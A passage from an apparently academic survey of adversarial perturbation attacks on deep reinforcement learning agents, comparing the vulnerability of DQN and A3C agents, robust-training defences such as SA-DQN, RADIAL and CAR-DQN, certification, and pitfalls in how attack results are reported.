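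A Q-network can have a small average error and still make large errors close to every state. Suppose the states are the points from 0 to 1, and the exact Q-values are 1 for "up" and 0 for "down" everywhere. A network matches these values except in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide, where it gives "down" a value of 2. The intervals cover a thousandth of the line, so the average error for "down" is only 0.002, and without an attacker the agent almost always plays correctly. But the centres of the intervals are 0.01 apart, so no state is more than 0.005 from one. An attacker who can shift the observed state by up to 0.005 can therefore make the agent choose "down" in every state, while a random shift of the same size would land in an interval about once in a thousand tries.

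Limiting the largest error helps, because if every error is below 0.5, "up" always stays above 0.5 and "down" below it, and the attacker can't reverse them. Squaring the errors doesn't help, because the average squared error is still only 0.004.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this with a constructed decision problem. They show that a Q-function can have an arbitrarily small error, measured by the average absolute error, the average squared error or the average of any higher power, and still have a harmful perturbation near almost every state. If the largest error (the infinity norm) is small enough, the vulnerable states shrink to a strip about 2ε wide, plus a remainder that shrinks with the error. The theorem shows that such vulnerable Q-functions exist, but not that DQN training produces them.

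Training also can't measure the distance to Q\* directly, so it reduces the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If the largest Bellman error at any state and action is e, the largest error in the Q-values is at most e/(1 − γ), because each further step counts γ times as much as the one before. At γ = 0.99 this limit is 100e, so the largest Bellman error has to be very small to guarantee accurate Q-values. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which a small average Bellman error guarantees nothing about the largest error in the Q-values.

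They also trained agents on three versions of the error. Agents trained on the average absolute error scored close to the minimum under attack in all four games, while agents trained on an approximation of the largest error kept nearly all of their score. Agents trained on the squared error collapsed under attack in three games. In the fourth, Freeway, the agent scored about 22 with or without an attack, well below the 34 that an ordinary agent reached. It may have learned to keep crossing the road regardless of what was on the screen.

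This comparison changes two things, because the largest-error version also searches around each screen for the altered input with the worst error. When Li and colleagues used the same search but gave every screen in a training batch equal weight, the RoadRunner agent still kept about 90 per cent of its score under a PGD attack. So the search probably provides most of the protection. This makes sense because altered screens never appear in normal Atari play, so ordinary training doesn't check the error on them, whichever norm it uses.

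The theory and Korkmaz's results suggest different kinds of weakness, though a network could have both. Isolated errors near each screen would explain why random noise does so little, but not why one perturbation direction works across a whole game. A broad tilt in the network's outputs, like the one in the linear model, would explain that better.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restate the assumption as a limit on the attacker, who may only use altered inputs with the same best action as the original. They also extend the argument to methods that learn a policy directly. They rewrite the training objectives of PPO and REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, as average differences between probability distributions, and argue that robustness requires controlling the largest difference. A3C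 is also a policy-gradient method, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to be safe or to expect DQN to be weaker.

### Agents and image classifiers

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports that reinforcement learning agents can generally be more vulnerable than image classifiers, and attributes this to differences in loss and architecture.

The training loss is a plausible reason why small perturbations work on DQN. Training a classifier keeps widening the gap between the correct label's score and the others, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. DQN training instead pulls each Q-value towards a particular number, and the correct gap between two actions is often tiny. If a wrong move in Pong only delays a point by one decision, and the right move is worth 0.600, discounting at γ = 0.99 makes the wrong move worth 0.594. A perturbation then has to shift the difference between the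 two Q-values by only 0.006. The size of the perturbation needed also depends on how steeply the Q-values change with the input, so a network can compensate for a narrow gap only if its outputs are correspondingly flat.

A3C's actor is more like a classifier than DQN is, because training tends to widen the gap between its outputs. Training keeps raising the probability of actions that do better than expected, although the entropy bonus, which favours spread-out probabilities, limits how far the gap grows. The wider gap might make A3C harder to attack than DQN. Testing this would require comparing the gaps and gradients of both kinds of agent on the same screens.

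### DQN against A3C in three studies

Huang and colleagues found that DQN was more vulnerable than A3C, and Pong was among the clearest cases. Lin and colleagues used a Carlini–Wagner attack and also found DQN more vulnerable in most of their five games, but not in Pong.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* attacked both DQN and A2C in five games, but allowed larger perturbations against A2C in all of them. The table uses its scores to show each loss as a share of the largest possible loss, taking the lowest score to be −21 in Pong and 0 in the other games. PA-AD is the attack with a learned director.

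| Game | ε for DQN | ε for A2C | DQN loss, FGSM | A2C loss, FGSM | DQN loss, PA-AD | A2C loss, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 74% | 59% | 100% | 80% |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 0.001 | 50% | 34% | 84% | 69% |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 0.001 | 87% | 46% | 100% | 72% |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 63% | 73% | 100% | 92% |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 64% | 80% | 78% | almost 100% |

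These scores aren't directly comparable because the attacks on A2C had larger perturbation budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack does at least as much damage. Yet in Pong, Alien and Tutankham, A2C lost a smaller share of its score than DQN. Under PA-AD, the same was true in RoadRunner, where A2C's budget was four times DQN's. These results suggest that the DQN agents were easier to attack in those games. In Seaquest, A2C lost more, but its budget was ten times as large, so that result doesn't show which agent was easier to attack.

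He and colleagues' 2026 tests can't settle the question, because their single large budget made both agents' scores collapse.

### What else differs between the agents

An agent can be easy to attack because of its training algorithm or because of something else about that particular agent. In Seaquest, Huang and colleagues had only one A3C agent. Playing more episodes with that agent would give a more precise average, but wouldn't show how much a second A3C agent trained from different starting weights might differ.

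The agents also differed in skill and training. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, the DQN agent scored about six times as much as the A2C agent in Seaquest without an attack, although it had trained on fewer frames. Expressing each agent's score under attack as a percentage of its score without one adjusts for this gap, but not for the different game situations that a stronger player reaches.

The way the agents choose actions matters too. Suppose both a DQN and an A2C victim prefer the right action to a wrong one, and the attacker's softmax gives the DQN's actions the same probabilities as the A2C actor's:

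| Probability of the right action | DQN mistakes | A2C mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.55 to 0.45 | rise from 0% to 100% | rise from 45% to 55% |
| Falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | stay at 0% | rise from 10% to 40% |

When two actions are nearly tied, a small shift badly harms DQN but has little effect on A2C. A larger shift that leaves the top-ranked action unchanged harms only A2C. Some of the measured difference between the algorithms may therefore come from A2C sampling its actions. An experimenter could remove this effect by making the A2C agent always take its most probable action.

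The softmax temperature matters only for attacks on DQN. An attacker who tried several temperatures and kept the best would do at least as much damage as one with a fixed temperature. A fixed temperature can therefore make DQN look more robust than it is, but it can't explain why DQN looked weaker than A3C.

A very confident A3C policy may give the attacker too little gradient. If the preferred action has a probability close to 1, the loss barely changes with the input. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack by itself, but rounding can distort or remove the signs, as it can for a DQN victim when the temperature is too low. The A3C agent then looks robust because the attack has failed numerically. An attacker can avoid this by using the actor's outputs before the softmax, as the Carlini–Wagner attack usually does. Lin and colleagues' results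 with that attack make it less likely that weak gradients explain the whole difference between DQN and A3C.

### Whether stronger agents are more robust

Lin and colleagues suggested another explanation, which is that stronger agents may be harder to attack, since A3C generally plays Atari games better than DQN. They noted a similar finding for image classifiers. They based the suggestion on the algorithms' general reputation and did not compare skill and damage across their own agents. The exception in Pong seems to fit, because DQN played Pong better than A3C in Mnih and colleagues' 2016 tests, although those tests used different agents.

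The scores in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* mostly count against the idea that DQN is more vulnerable because it plays worse. Without an attack, the two agents scored 21 and 20 in Pong and 1,623 and 1,615 in Alien, yet DQN lost more under a smaller attack budget. In RoadRunner, the DQN agent scored about a third higher than the other agent without an attack, but PA-AD reduced its score by a larger percentage.

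Skill could still affect vulnerability among agents trained with the same algorithm. Behzadan and Munir found that FGSM succeeded less often against their DQN agent as training went on. But this effect has limits, since ordinary DQN agents that win every point in Pong can lose every point under a perturbation of one grey level. Li and colleagues' theory allows a Q-function to be right at nearly every state an agent normally meets, yet wrong at states very close to each of them.

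So far, DQN agents appear easier to attack than A3C and A2C agents in most of the games tested. Differences in skill don't seem to be the main reason, but the evidence doesn't show that the training algorithm itself is the cause.

### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of the algorithm, an experimenter would train perhaps ten agents with each method on every game, using the same image processing and convolutional layers, and attack all of them instead of only the best. Since DQN and A3C learn at different speeds, agents trained for the same time would differ in skill. The experimenter would therefore save each agent when it first reaches a set score, and repeat the comparison at several scores. This would also test whether more skilled agents are harder to attack.

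Both kinds of agent should then face the same range of budgets, starting low enough that neither collapses. The most useful measure would be the smallest ε that halves each agent's return, measured from the lowest possible score. The attacks should include a multi-step search on the outputs before the softmax, and the A3C agents should be tested both when sampling actions and when always taking the most probable one. If a smaller ε still halved DQN's return when both agents took their top action, sampling could not explain the difference. If the difference disappeared, A3C's apparent advantage would come from sampling its actions rather than from what its network has learned.

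## Attacking agents trained to resist

Most of the agents described so far learned only from unaltered screens. A developer who expects an attack can include altered screens in the training, or train the network to choose the same action when the input changes slightly. An attacker who has the retrained network's weights can still attack it in the same way.

### Retraining on attacked frames

Kos and Song further trained their Pong-playing A3C agent while perturbing every frame with either random noise or FGSM at ε = 0.001 or 0.005. Once the agent played well again, they fixed its weights and attacked it with FGSM at values of ε from 0.001 to 0.01. With enough noise or FGSM perturbation in the retraining, the agent withstood the attack, even at values of ε well above or below the one it had trained on. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based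 attacks might still succeed.

Zhang and colleagues got a much worse result with DQN. They used a method from Behzadan and Munir, perturbing half the frames during training, which made the agent play worse and gave it almost no protection. In Pong it averaged 10.1 points without an attack, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent, and lost every point under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. In RoadRunner it scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 with one.

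An agent attacked during training keeps making mistakes, so it spends much of its training in losing positions, which probably explains some of the lost skill. PPO agents that control Hopper, the one-legged robot, lost even more. Those attacked at half of their training steps averaged a reward of 174 in tests without attacks, compared with 3,168 for ordinary agents.

The two Pong results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways. One agent used A3C and the other DQN, their training schedules differed, and Kos and Song attacked with one gradient step while Zhang and colleagues used ten. A larger budget can't explain the difference, since 1/255 is about 0.0039, which lies within the range Kos and Song tested.

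### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Retraining against FGSM corrects the agent only at the altered inputs that FGSM produces. The network can satisfy this training by making its first gradient misleading, while harmful inputs remain nearby. Suppose an agent prefers "up" to "down", and an attacker can shift the input by up to 0.004 in either direction along one line:

| Shift | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0 | +0.001 | +0.004 |
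|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of "up" over "down" | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

At the clean input, the lead of "up" over "down" shrinks slightly towards the right. FGSM therefore jumps to +0.004, but "up" is further ahead there, so the attack fails. PGD with small steps from the clean input gets stuck near +0.001. If PGD starts from a random point near −0.003, it moves left to −0.004 and the agent plays "down". Someone who tested this agent only with FGSM would conclude that it is robust.

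Researchers working on image classifiers have often made this mistake. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that used stronger attacks to break 13 recently published defences.

### A penalty on changed actions

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, SA-DQN, leaves the game undisturbed during training and adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss. For each screen s in a training batch, let a\* be the action the network currently prefers. The penalty is

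max{ max [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c }

where the inner maximum runs over every allowed input ŝ in B(s) and every action a other than a\*. It measures how far a rival action can get ahead of the preferred one within the budget. Training lowers this number until the preferred action leads by at least c, a small positive constant, at every allowed input. Beyond that point the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

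For example, the invented victim from the comparison of MinBest and MinQ preferred "up" on the clean screen. On the brighter screen, "stay" was ahead by 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23, and on the darker one, "down" was ahead by 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02. If these were the only allowed changes, the penalty would be 0.23, and training would work on the brighter screen first.

The penalty treats the network's own choice as correct, as FGSM does. If the agent prefers a bad action, the penalty makes that mistake harder to unlearn. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained without the penalty for the first 1.5 million steps, then raised the budget gradually from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million.

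Finding the worst ŝ exactly is too hard, so the paper tries two approximations. One uses PGD to search for a harmful input, but the search may miss the worst one and make the penalty too small. The other uses convex relaxation to calculate an upper bound on how far any rival action's value could exceed the chosen action's. This bound may be far too large.

The simplest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation, which gives every input value a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. If a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ and each input can move by 0.004, the output can move by at most 0.008 + 0.012 = 0.020. The bounds become loose because the method treats the ranges as independent. Two units that copy the same pixel always have equal outputs, but their ranges allow a difference of up to 0.008, and such errors can grow from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues used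 a tighter but slower method, and training took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for an ordinary DQN.

The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, without an attack and under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 / −21 | 34 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| DQN retrained on attacked frames | 10.1 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 |
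| SA-DQN with PGD | 21 / 21 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| SA-DQN with convex bounds | 21 / 21 | 30 / 30 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Training with bounds protected agents better than training with PGD in Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. In RoadRunner, the attack cut the score of the agent trained with PGD from 34,032 to 20,402, while the agent trained with bounds scored about 44,700 with or without the attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran a 50-step PGD attack with the same objective on the agents trained with bounds, and the scores fell no further. An attack with a different objective might still lower them.

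### What certification guarantees

The bounds can also prove that an attack will fail at a given step. If no rival action's upper bound exceeds zero, no allowed input changes the agent's action. The action certification rate is the share of steps in an episode for which such a proof exists. SA-DQN with convex bounds reached a rate of 1.000 in Pong and Freeway, 0.984 in BankHeist and 0.475 in RoadRunner.

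At a certified step, the attacker can't change the action, so the reward and the next state are the same as without an attack. If every step of an episode is certified, the attacker can't change the return from that starting position either. This holds for every attack within the budget, including PA-AD, the planning attack from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*

The guarantee weakens quickly once some steps lack certificates. With 40 uncertified steps and two possible actions at each, finding the worst return could require playing out about 10¹² games. A certification rate of 0.98 doesn't mean that the agent keeps 98 per cent of its score, since two well-chosen actions were enough to lose a point in Pong in the critical-point attack. A mistake at one uncertified step can also take the agent to screens that never appeared during the measurement.

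An agent with a low rate can still withstand attacks. SA-DQN trained with PGD had a rate of zero in Pong but won every point under attack. The agent may have resisted every allowed change while the bounds were too loose to prove it. A high rate also doesn't show that an agent plays well, since a policy that ignored the screen would have a rate of 1 at any budget.

The rate also depends on how researchers measure it. For SA-DQN in RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues reported 0.475, Oikarinen and colleagues reported 0.602, and Li and colleagues reported 0.819 in 2025. Different bounding methods or different versions of the trained agent could cause these differences.

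### RADIAL and the greedy worst case

SA-DQN penalises the agent when its preferred action lacks a clear lead over the others, even if another action is just as good. In Pong, for example, it penalises the agent for switching between two actions that both move the paddle up. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed, weights each alternative action by how much the agent would lose by choosing it.

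For a DQN agent, RADIAL calculates the range of Q-values that each action can have within the budget. It penalises another action if the top of that action's range comes too close to the bottom of the range for the action the agent took. It then multiplies the penalty by the difference between the two actions' clean Q-values.

Suppose "up", "stay" and "down" have Q-values of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.30, and a perturbation can move each by 0.06. RADIAL also uses a margin of half the difference between two actions' unperturbed Q-values.

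| Rival | Top of its range | Bottom of range for "up" | Margin | Overlap with margin | Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.0022 |
| down | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.0040 |

"Stay" overlaps more with "up", but "down" gets the larger penalty because it would be a worse choice for the agent. For A3C agents, the method measures overlap in the actor's outputs before the softmax and weights it by the difference in action probabilities.

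RADIAL uses plain interval bounds, which Zhang and colleagues had avoided because they considered them too loose and unstable for training. RADIAL still worked well and trained in 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

Oikarinen and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no attack, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step it does the following:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each action's Q-value, or probability for A3C, can take within the budget.
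2. Keep every action whose highest value is at least as large as the largest of the lowest values. An attacker might be able to cause any of these.
3. Play whichever of them has the lowest Q-value or probability on the clean input.
4. Add the reward to the total and continue from the next state.

In the example above, the largest of the lowest values is 0.44. "Stay" can reach 0.54, but "down" can reach only 0.36, so the test selects "stay".

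The greedy test's result can be too low, because loose bounds may allow actions that no perturbation could cause. It can also be too high, because the test considers each step separately and may miss a worse sequence of actions. Oikarinen and colleagues checked for results that were too high in short stretches of Freeway, where they could try every sequence of allowed actions. The greedy test gave the same result as the full search at three of five budgets. At the other two, it gave the same result in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in three.

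In RoadRunner, SA-DQN with convex bounds kept 44,300 points under PGD, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0. RADIAL-DQN scored 44,445 under PGD and had a greedy worst-case reward of 45,770. The two agents look equally safe under PGD, but only RADIAL-DQN has evidence of safety that doesn't depend on how well an attack's search works. SA-DQN's worst-case reward of 0 could come from a real weakness or loose bounds.

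### An untrained defence in A3C

Ordinary A3C agents in the same experiments resisted PGD surprisingly well. At ε = 1/255, A3C kept all 21 points in Pong, 31,040 of 34,420 in RoadRunner and 1,103 of 1,109 in BankHeist, while ordinary DQN agents lost nearly everything at the same ε. But in the greedy test, A3C scored −21 in Pong, 0 in RoadRunner and 0.5 in BankHeist.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the resistance to PGD partly to the A3C network's max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small area and so may ignore many small changes. They also suggest that A3C's more random training prepares the agent to recover from an occasional wrong action. If the first explanation is right, the result reflects the network's design more than the A3C algorithm.

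Other results suggest this resistance may not be typical. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, one-step FGSM at ε = 0.0005, about an eighth of this budget, cut an A2C agent's Pong score from 20 to −4. That agent sampled its actions, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agents took the most probable action. PGD may also have failed because it lacked a usable gradient. Attacking the outputs before the softmax would test this.

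RADIAL training helped A3C most at larger perturbation budgets. At ε = 5/255, or five grey levels, ordinary A3C scored 350 in RoadRunner, while RADIAL-A3C scored 31,545 and RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820.

### CAR-DQN and larger budgets

SA-DQN and RADIAL both add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, and a weight update that lowers one can raise the other. CAR-DQN, which is based on Li and colleagues' theory about the largest error, changes the ordinary loss itself. For each recorded step, it calculates a target from the real reward and the clean next screen, finds the altered screen where the Q-value is furthest from that target, and trains the network to bring that Q-value closer to the target.

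CAR-DQN also gives more weight to the steps with the largest errors in a batch, and a parameter λ controls how much more. Training on only the worst step wasted most of the data, and the resulting RoadRunner agent scored 25,160 without an attack, compared with 49,500 for λ = 1.

Li and colleagues compared CAR-DQN with SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN, a 2022 method that trains a separate estimate of the worst-case value. All the agents trained with a budget of 1/255, and SA-DQN and CAR-DQN used convex bounds in this comparison. The table gives the lower of two average scores, one under ten-step PGD and one under an attack with the MinBest objective.

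| Game | Budget | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | none | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 1/255 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 5/255 | −19.6 | 4.9 | 20.6 | 21 |
| Freeway | none | 30.0 | 33.1 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Freeway | 1/255 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Freeway | 5/255 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | none | 1,236 | 1,342 | 1,315 | 1,350 |
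| BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,232 | 1,342 | 1,312 | 1,347 |
| BankHeist | 5/255 | 1,030 | 733 | 1,041 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | none | 46,372 | 46,224 | 43,686 | 49,398 |
| RoadRunner | 1/255 | 44,960 | 45,990 | 45,636 | 47,526 |
| RoadRunner | 5/255 | 3,074 | 23,248 | 6,538 | 15,592 |

At the perturbation budget used in training, all four methods kept nearly all of their scores. At five times that budget, CAR-DQN did best in Pong and BankHeist, and RADIAL-DQN did best in RoadRunner. SA-DQN had a certificate for every step in Pong at 1/255, but lost almost every point at 5/255.

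Both attacks are designed to move the agent off its preferred action, but an evaluation that used only one of them would have overrated one of the agents. At 5/255 in Pong, RADIAL-DQN still scored the full 21 points under PGD but only 4.9 under MinBest. SA-DQN did worse under PGD, scoring −19.6 compared with −9.5 under MinBest.

Some attacks raised the score. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, RADIAL-DQN averaged 33.2 in Freeway without an attack and 33.4 under PGD at 3/255. They attributed this to the agent preferring actions that weren't the best ones.

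The choice of games limits the comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose these four games because they are easy for Q-learning agents, and their own A3C agent failed to learn Freeway at all.

### Learned attackers against trained defences

Neither attack in that comparison plans ahead. Li and colleagues also tested learned attackers that do, against PPO agents that control simulated robots, and planning made a large difference. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, SA-PPO (the PPO version of SA-DQN) averaged a reward of 4,875 without an attack and 4,833 under MaxDiff, which treats each step separately. PA-AD, a learned attacker, cut that to 997. The PPO version of WocaR averaged 4,373 under MaxDiff and 1,064 under PA-AD.

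CAR-PPO, the PPO version of CAR-DQN, scored 4,303 under PA-AD, compared with 4,755 without an attack. But this result depends heavily on λ. Li and colleagues reported the result for λ = 100, while agents with λ = 10 and λ = 1,000 fell to 1,416 and 1,362. Someone using the method on a new task would need to test values of λ against a strong attack to find the right one.

We can't infer from the robots' results how far PA-AD would lower the Atari scores. PA-AD could do little or nothing where nearly every step has a certificate, as for SA-DQN in Pong at 1/255. CAR-DQN's certification rate in RoadRunner was 0.760, so a planning attacker could try to change the agent's action on about a quarter of the steps.

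### Changes outside the budget

Many harmless-looking changes exceed a budget of one grey level. Brightening the whole screen by ten levels is ten times the budget, although a person would play Pong just as well. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white and vice versa, which is close to the largest change a pixel can undergo. An agent trained to resist tiny changes may never have learned to track the ball's position and ignore the background's brightness.

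Korkmaz has based this criticism on tests of hardened agents. Li and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Korkmaz found SA-DQN and RADIAL agents still vulnerable to sensitive directions that don't depend on the particular policy. In Korkmaz's 2022 experiments, perturbations from ordinary agents had already seriously harmed hardened ones. Those experiments limited the Euclidean length of a perturbation, so it could change a few pixels by far more than one grey level.

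Oikarinen and colleagues say that their method, RADIAL, addresses only perturbations within a norm limit. They avoid calling it a certified defence because training can't provide certificates for screens the agent hasn't seen, and they warn that terms such as "certified defense" may sound too convincing to people outside the field. The method could extend to rotations or changes in brightness and colour, with bounds for those changes, but they leave this to future work.

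This reply is accurate about what the proofs cover, but it also means that a high certification rate at 1/255 isn't evidence that an agent understands the screen. The criticism is strongest for changes that leave the right action the same, such as a brighter background, because a good player should cope with them.

An attacker can also change what the image means, for example by erasing the ball in Pong and drawing it somewhere else. The best response to the altered screen may then be a mistake in the real game. Training the agent to keep its original action on such a screen would also teach it to ignore real balls. A defender could instead look for signs that the screen is false, such as a ball that jumps between frames.

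### The cost in ordinary play

In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, the attacker can present any state as any other, and a policy that resists attacks has to give up some reward. Picking actions at random is worth 50 from every state, attacked or not, which is half of what the best ordinary policy earns without an attack. Always taking action 1 is worth 0 from the first state and 100 from the other two. No policy is best from every starting state under attack, so the designer has to choose which states matter more.

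That attacker is much stronger than one who can change each pixel by only one grey level. If the best action stays the same under attack, as Li and colleagues assume, an agent can learn to resist attacks without scoring lower when there is no attack. Their measurements mostly support this for Atari. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scored 33.9 in Freeway and 1,317 in BankHeist, while CAR-DQN scored 33.2 and 1,350. SA-DQN scored only 30.0 and 1,236, so some of its loss came from the training method.

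CAR-DQN also outscored the ordinary agent in RoadRunner, by 49,398 to 41,492. But CAR-DQN started from an ordinary agent trained for 6 million steps and then trained for another 4.5 million, so some of its lead may come from the extra training. A fair test of whether robust training lowers scores would give the ordinary agent the same total number of steps.

How much robust training lowers an agent's score in the absence of an attack can also depend on whether the agent has seen a level before. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of three games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. In Jumper, RADIAL lowered the average score from 8.69 to 6.59 on the training levels, and from 4.22 to 3.85 on the full range of levels, most of them new to the agents. In the other two games, Fruitbot and CoinRun, RADIAL also lowered the scores on the training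 levels but made almost no difference on the full range.

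## How results are measured and reported

Researchers may report an attack's effect as the agent's average score under attack, the percentage of its score lost, or the share of its actions that changed. Two groups can therefore run the same attack on the same game and publish numbers that look unrelated. Each measure leaves something out, and the result also depends on how many episodes and trained agents the researchers tested.

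### Return against budget

Huang and colleagues plotted the average return at several perturbation budgets, which is still the most informative way to present an attack. Unlike a result at a single budget, the curve shows how large a perturbation must be before the return falls and how quickly the return then reaches its minimum.

Comparing budgets requires a common unit, such as grey levels. If a program scales pixels to a range of width w, a budget of ε equals 255 · ε / w grey levels. The same ε is therefore half as many grey levels on a scale from −1 to 1 as on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

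| Published budget | Grey levels | Example | Largest change an 8-bit image can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.05 | FGSM and PA-AD on DQN in Pong | none |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | The 2017 FGSM tests | none |
| 1/255 | 1 | Ten-step PGD on DQN | 1 level |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | Carlini–Wagner attack with the preference rule | 1 level |
| 24/255 | 24 | A 2026 attack on DreamerV3, described below | 24 levels |

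A limit L on the Euclidean length of a perturbation to d inputs corresponds to a typical change of 255 · L / √d grey levels per input. Some pixels may change by more, because the attacker can concentrate the perturbation on a few of them.

The last column assumes that the clean image contains whole grey levels. Shrinking the screen can produce fractional levels, and a small change can then push a pixel over a rounding boundary. For example, 120.40 rounds to 120, but adding 0.26 gives 120.66, which rounds to 121. To find out whether an attack still works in 8-bit images, a researcher has to round the altered images, give them to the agent and measure the return again.

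*RoAd-RL*, the 2026 benchmark, is also a software library that lets researchers combine any agent, attack and defence and run them under the same conditions. It summarises the curve as the area under it divided by the area for the same agent without an attack. The tests used budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, so the interval from 0.025 to 0.05 makes up half the width. If straight lines join the points, an agent that keeps its full score up to 0.025 and scores nothing at 0.05 gets 0.75. An agent that falls to 74 per cent at 0.005 and stays there also gets 0.75, although small perturbations harm only this second agent.

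A number of 1 or above doesn't mean that an agent is robust. In the LunarLander tests, a PPO agent got 1.28 under FGSM and 1.43 under PGD. *RoAd-RL* explains that this agent played poorly before any attack, and that small perturbations sometimes improved its play by accident before larger ones ruined it. In Highway, a driving simulation, another PPO agent got exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence. That agent may be robust, but an agent that ignored its input would get the same result.

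The benchmark also shows why researchers should test a defence without an attack. Averaging the last three observations slightly raised the LunarLander DQN agent's figure under FGSM, from 0.793 to 0.805. A detector that replaces suspicious inputs with earlier ones lowered it to −2.018, so this defence did far more damage than the attack.

### Why percentage drops mislead

A Pong agent whose score falls from 21 to −10 has lost 31 points. That is 148 per cent of its clean score (its score without an attack), but only 74 per cent of the 42 points between the best and worst possible results. A more useful measure divides the loss by the largest loss the agent could have suffered:

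loss = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

Some games have no obvious lowest score. Researchers can use the average score of random play instead, as long as they state it.

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the drop in score as a percentage of the clean score. It attacks DreamerV3, a world-model agent, which learns to predict how its surroundings will change and chooses actions from an internal state that it updates with every image. The attack cut the agent's Pong score from 21 to 3, a reported drop of 85.71 per cent. Pong scores range from 21 to −21, so the drop is 43 per cent of the full range, and the agent still finished ahead of its opponent on average.

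Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, attacked DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games and used a slightly different formula:

D = (clean score − attacked score) / ( |clean score| + 1 )

Adding 1 avoids division by zero, but D can still exceed 1 in games that allow negative scores. In Pong, D was 1.971. A fall from 19.6 to −21 would give this value, and a fall from 15 to −16.5 would give nearly the same value. Guo and colleagues don't list the clean scores, so readers can't tell what the agent scored under attack.

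The new method's mean drop of 1.034 also depends heavily on one game, PrivateEye, where the drop was 7.146. Without that game the mean is 0.79, and the median over all 26 games is 0.81. Leaving out PrivateEye lowers the strongest comparison method's mean from 0.50 to 0.42, so the new method keeps a clear lead, but an average drop of more than 100 per cent overstates the drop in a typical game.

Attacks with very different outcomes can have the same average score, even when it is well normalised. For example, halving the score in every episode gives the same mean as reducing the score to zero in half of them. *RoAd-RL* can also compute conditional value at risk, the average over the worst episodes, which would distinguish these two attacks.

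### A changed action that costs nothing

The flip rate is the share of the agent's actions that a perturbation changes. It doesn't depend on the game's scoring system, but it counts harmless and harmful changes equally.

Suppose a Pong paddle moves 4 pixels per decision and is 12 pixels, or three decisions, from where the ball will arrive. The ball is 40 decisions away when a perturbation makes the agent move the wrong way once. The paddle is now 16 pixels away and needs four decisions, but it has 39 left. It still reaches the ball in time, so the agent loses no points from the changed action.

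If the same mistake happens when the ball is three decisions away, the paddle has only two decisions left to cover 16 pixels. It ends up 8 pixels short and the agent loses the point, so this attack affects the score and the other does not, even though each changed one action.

The drops and flip rates that Guo and colleagues measured show how loose the connection can be:

| Game | Actions changed | Drop, D |
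|---|---|---|
| Pong | 32% | 1.971 |
| Seaquest | 65% | 0.275 |
| Freeway | 52% | 0.000 |

In Freeway, the drop in score was exactly zero under all four types of attack. The attacks may have been harmless, but the drop would also be zero if the agent never scored even without an attack. Its clean score would show which explanation is correct.

Buttons with the same effect inflate the flip rate further. If each of Pong's three effects has two buttons and an attack switches the agent to one of the other five buttons at random, one switch in five, on average, changes nothing in the game.

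Flip rates can also be misleading when an agent samples its actions. If an A3C agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two independent samples differ 46 per cent of the time, so comparing sampled actions would show a high flip rate even without an attack. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing the most probable actions, while Wang and colleagues compare the whole distributions using the KL divergence. Neither comparison measures how much an attack reduces the reward. On a simulated walking robot, the attack with the largest divergence, 1.35, cut the reward by 17 per cent, while Wang and colleagues' attack had a divergence of 1.13 and cut it by 26 per cent.

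### Attack rate and target states

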